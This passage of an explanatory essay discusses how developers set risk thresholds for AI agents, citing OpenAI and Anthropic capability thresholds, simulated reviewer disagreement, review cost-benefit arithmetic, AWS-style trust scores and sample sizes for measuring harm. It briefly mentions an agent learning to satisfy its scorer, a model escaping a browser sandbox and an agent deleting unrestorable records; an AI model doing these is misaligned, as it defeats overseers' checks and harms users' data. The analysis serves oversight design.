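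OpenAI can't base its High and Critical thresholds on measured harm, because they are meant to prevent harms that haven't happened yet. It can measure whether a model breaks out of a browser's sandbox, but experts have to judge how likely that ability is to lead to a disaster. Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds show how unsettled these judgments are. According to GovAI, Anthropic's February rewrite replaced two thresholds for automating AI research with one. The lower of the two had applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

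Experts may disagree even about everyday actions. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers. But much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, and better data on agents wouldn't settle that.

### Acting on rough thresholds

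The best argument for rough thresholds is that many decisions are clear even when the estimates are poor. Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. A review that costs $0.50 and catches 13.6% of harmful actions prevents an expected $13.60 of losses, so it would still break even if the estimated loss were 27 times too high. For an edit with the same chance of causing a $10 loss, the review prevents about one cent of expected losses. Better data would matter mainly for actions between these extremes.

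A developer also can't avoid having a threshold, since letting an agent do everything sets one, and so does requiring approval for every action. A written number at least gives colleagues something to question and to change after an incident. When a possible harm is severe, it may happen before measurements are available, which is why OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure that the model had reached Critical.

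The first objection to a specific threshold is that it is falsely precise. Under AWS's design, an agent that keeps its score at 96 can gain full access, but one at 95 can't. If accuracy is the share of the last 50 actions that were correct, and an agent's true rate is 90%, luck alone will typically move its accuracy by about 4 points and its total score by about 1, so its tier can depend on chance. If many companies copy the template, its numbers may come to look like an established standard without anyone having tested them.

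Fixed thresholds can also distort the judgments they depend on. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. A team that wants an agent promoted has a similar reason to record a failure as a harmless anomaly, and an agent trained to score well may learn to satisfy the scorer. Anthropic also warns against laws that require a person to approve every action, which could add work without making anyone safer. The company sells the agents such laws would restrict, but its testers' 13.6% catch rate supports the concern.

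These objections matter most when a developer uses a rough threshold to widen permissions for irreversible actions. A developer who sets the threshold too strictly loses time but can relax it later. If it is too loose, an agent with a good score may delete data that nobody can restore. A short clean record is a reasonable basis for letting an agent edit files in a sandbox without asking, but a poor one for letting it delete customers' records.

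Companies could replace some rough estimates with measurements by randomly assigning teams to different thresholds and counting the harmful actions. Suppose one threshold allows one harmful action in every 1,000 and a stricter one allows one in every 2,000. Each group would need about 47,000 independent actions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One agent making 1,000 tool calls a week would take 47 weeks to supply one group's actions, but 50 such agents could do it in a week. For harms a thousand times rarer, each group would need about 47 million actions.
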